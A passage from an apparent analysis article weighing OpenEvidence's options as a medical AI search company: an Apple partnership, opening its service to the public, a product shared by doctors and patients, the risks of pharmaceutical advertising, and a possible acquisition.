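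Apple might instead drop OpenEvidence and keep what it has learned. It already builds its AI into health products, including its latest watches, as 01net's *Apple advances health and fitness capabilities using Apple Intelligence* describes. If Apple already does the plain-language rewriting, as it told ABC News, it still lacks the medical search and the journal licences. It could buy licences itself and run the search on models it already has. That would take time, but it would cost much less than $15 billion. Apple could also offer nothing if the results are poor enough, because a company that sells hundreds of millions of devices has more to lose from one widely reported death than it would gain from a health chatbot.

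OpenEvidence could also open its own service to the public. It has done so for breast cancer patients, and the study will show whether its technology works for lay users. But the business case looks weak without either ads or a large subscriber base, and OpenEvidence's chief medical officer said a year before the study that the company didn't want to help cut doctors out. In February 2026, Robinson listed pharmacists, nurses, medical students and other countries as ways to grow, but didn't mention patients. OpenEvidence has since left the EU and the United Kingdom, so growth abroad is harder than he expected, which may have made the American public more attractive.

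A product that doctors and patients share would suit the company better. Doctors could prescribe access, as in UCSF's planned trial, and before an appointment they could read what their patients had asked. The free hospital deployments would let OpenEvidence reach those patients through their doctors' record systems. Robert Wachter supports shared tools in Apple's announcement, but he isn't a neutral observer, since MedCity News lists him among OpenEvidence's notable users.

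Advertising would be a serious problem for such a product. If a drug company could advertise to both patients and doctors, it could reach a patient the evening before an appointment and the doctor during it. The patient would ask about a drug whose name the doctor had just seen, and each might take the other's interest as a sign that the drug was a good choice. OpenEvidence could avoid this by showing patients no ads and never using their questions to choose the doctor's ads, but hospitals should get both commitments in writing before agreeing to anything.

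A sale could change all of these plans. Battelle predicted one in January 2026, and by July a source had confirmed talks to The Information. The potential buyer's name isn't public, and nothing indicates that it was Apple, whose largest purchase was the headphone maker Beats, for $3 billion in 2014. A buyer such as Google or Microsoft could provide the computing capacity and would probably want the doctors more than the study. Apple would then rely on a competitor for its medical answers and would have good reason to look elsewhere. The journals might also reconsider, because they licensed their archives to a specialist company that doctors trusted, not to one of the world's largest AI developers.
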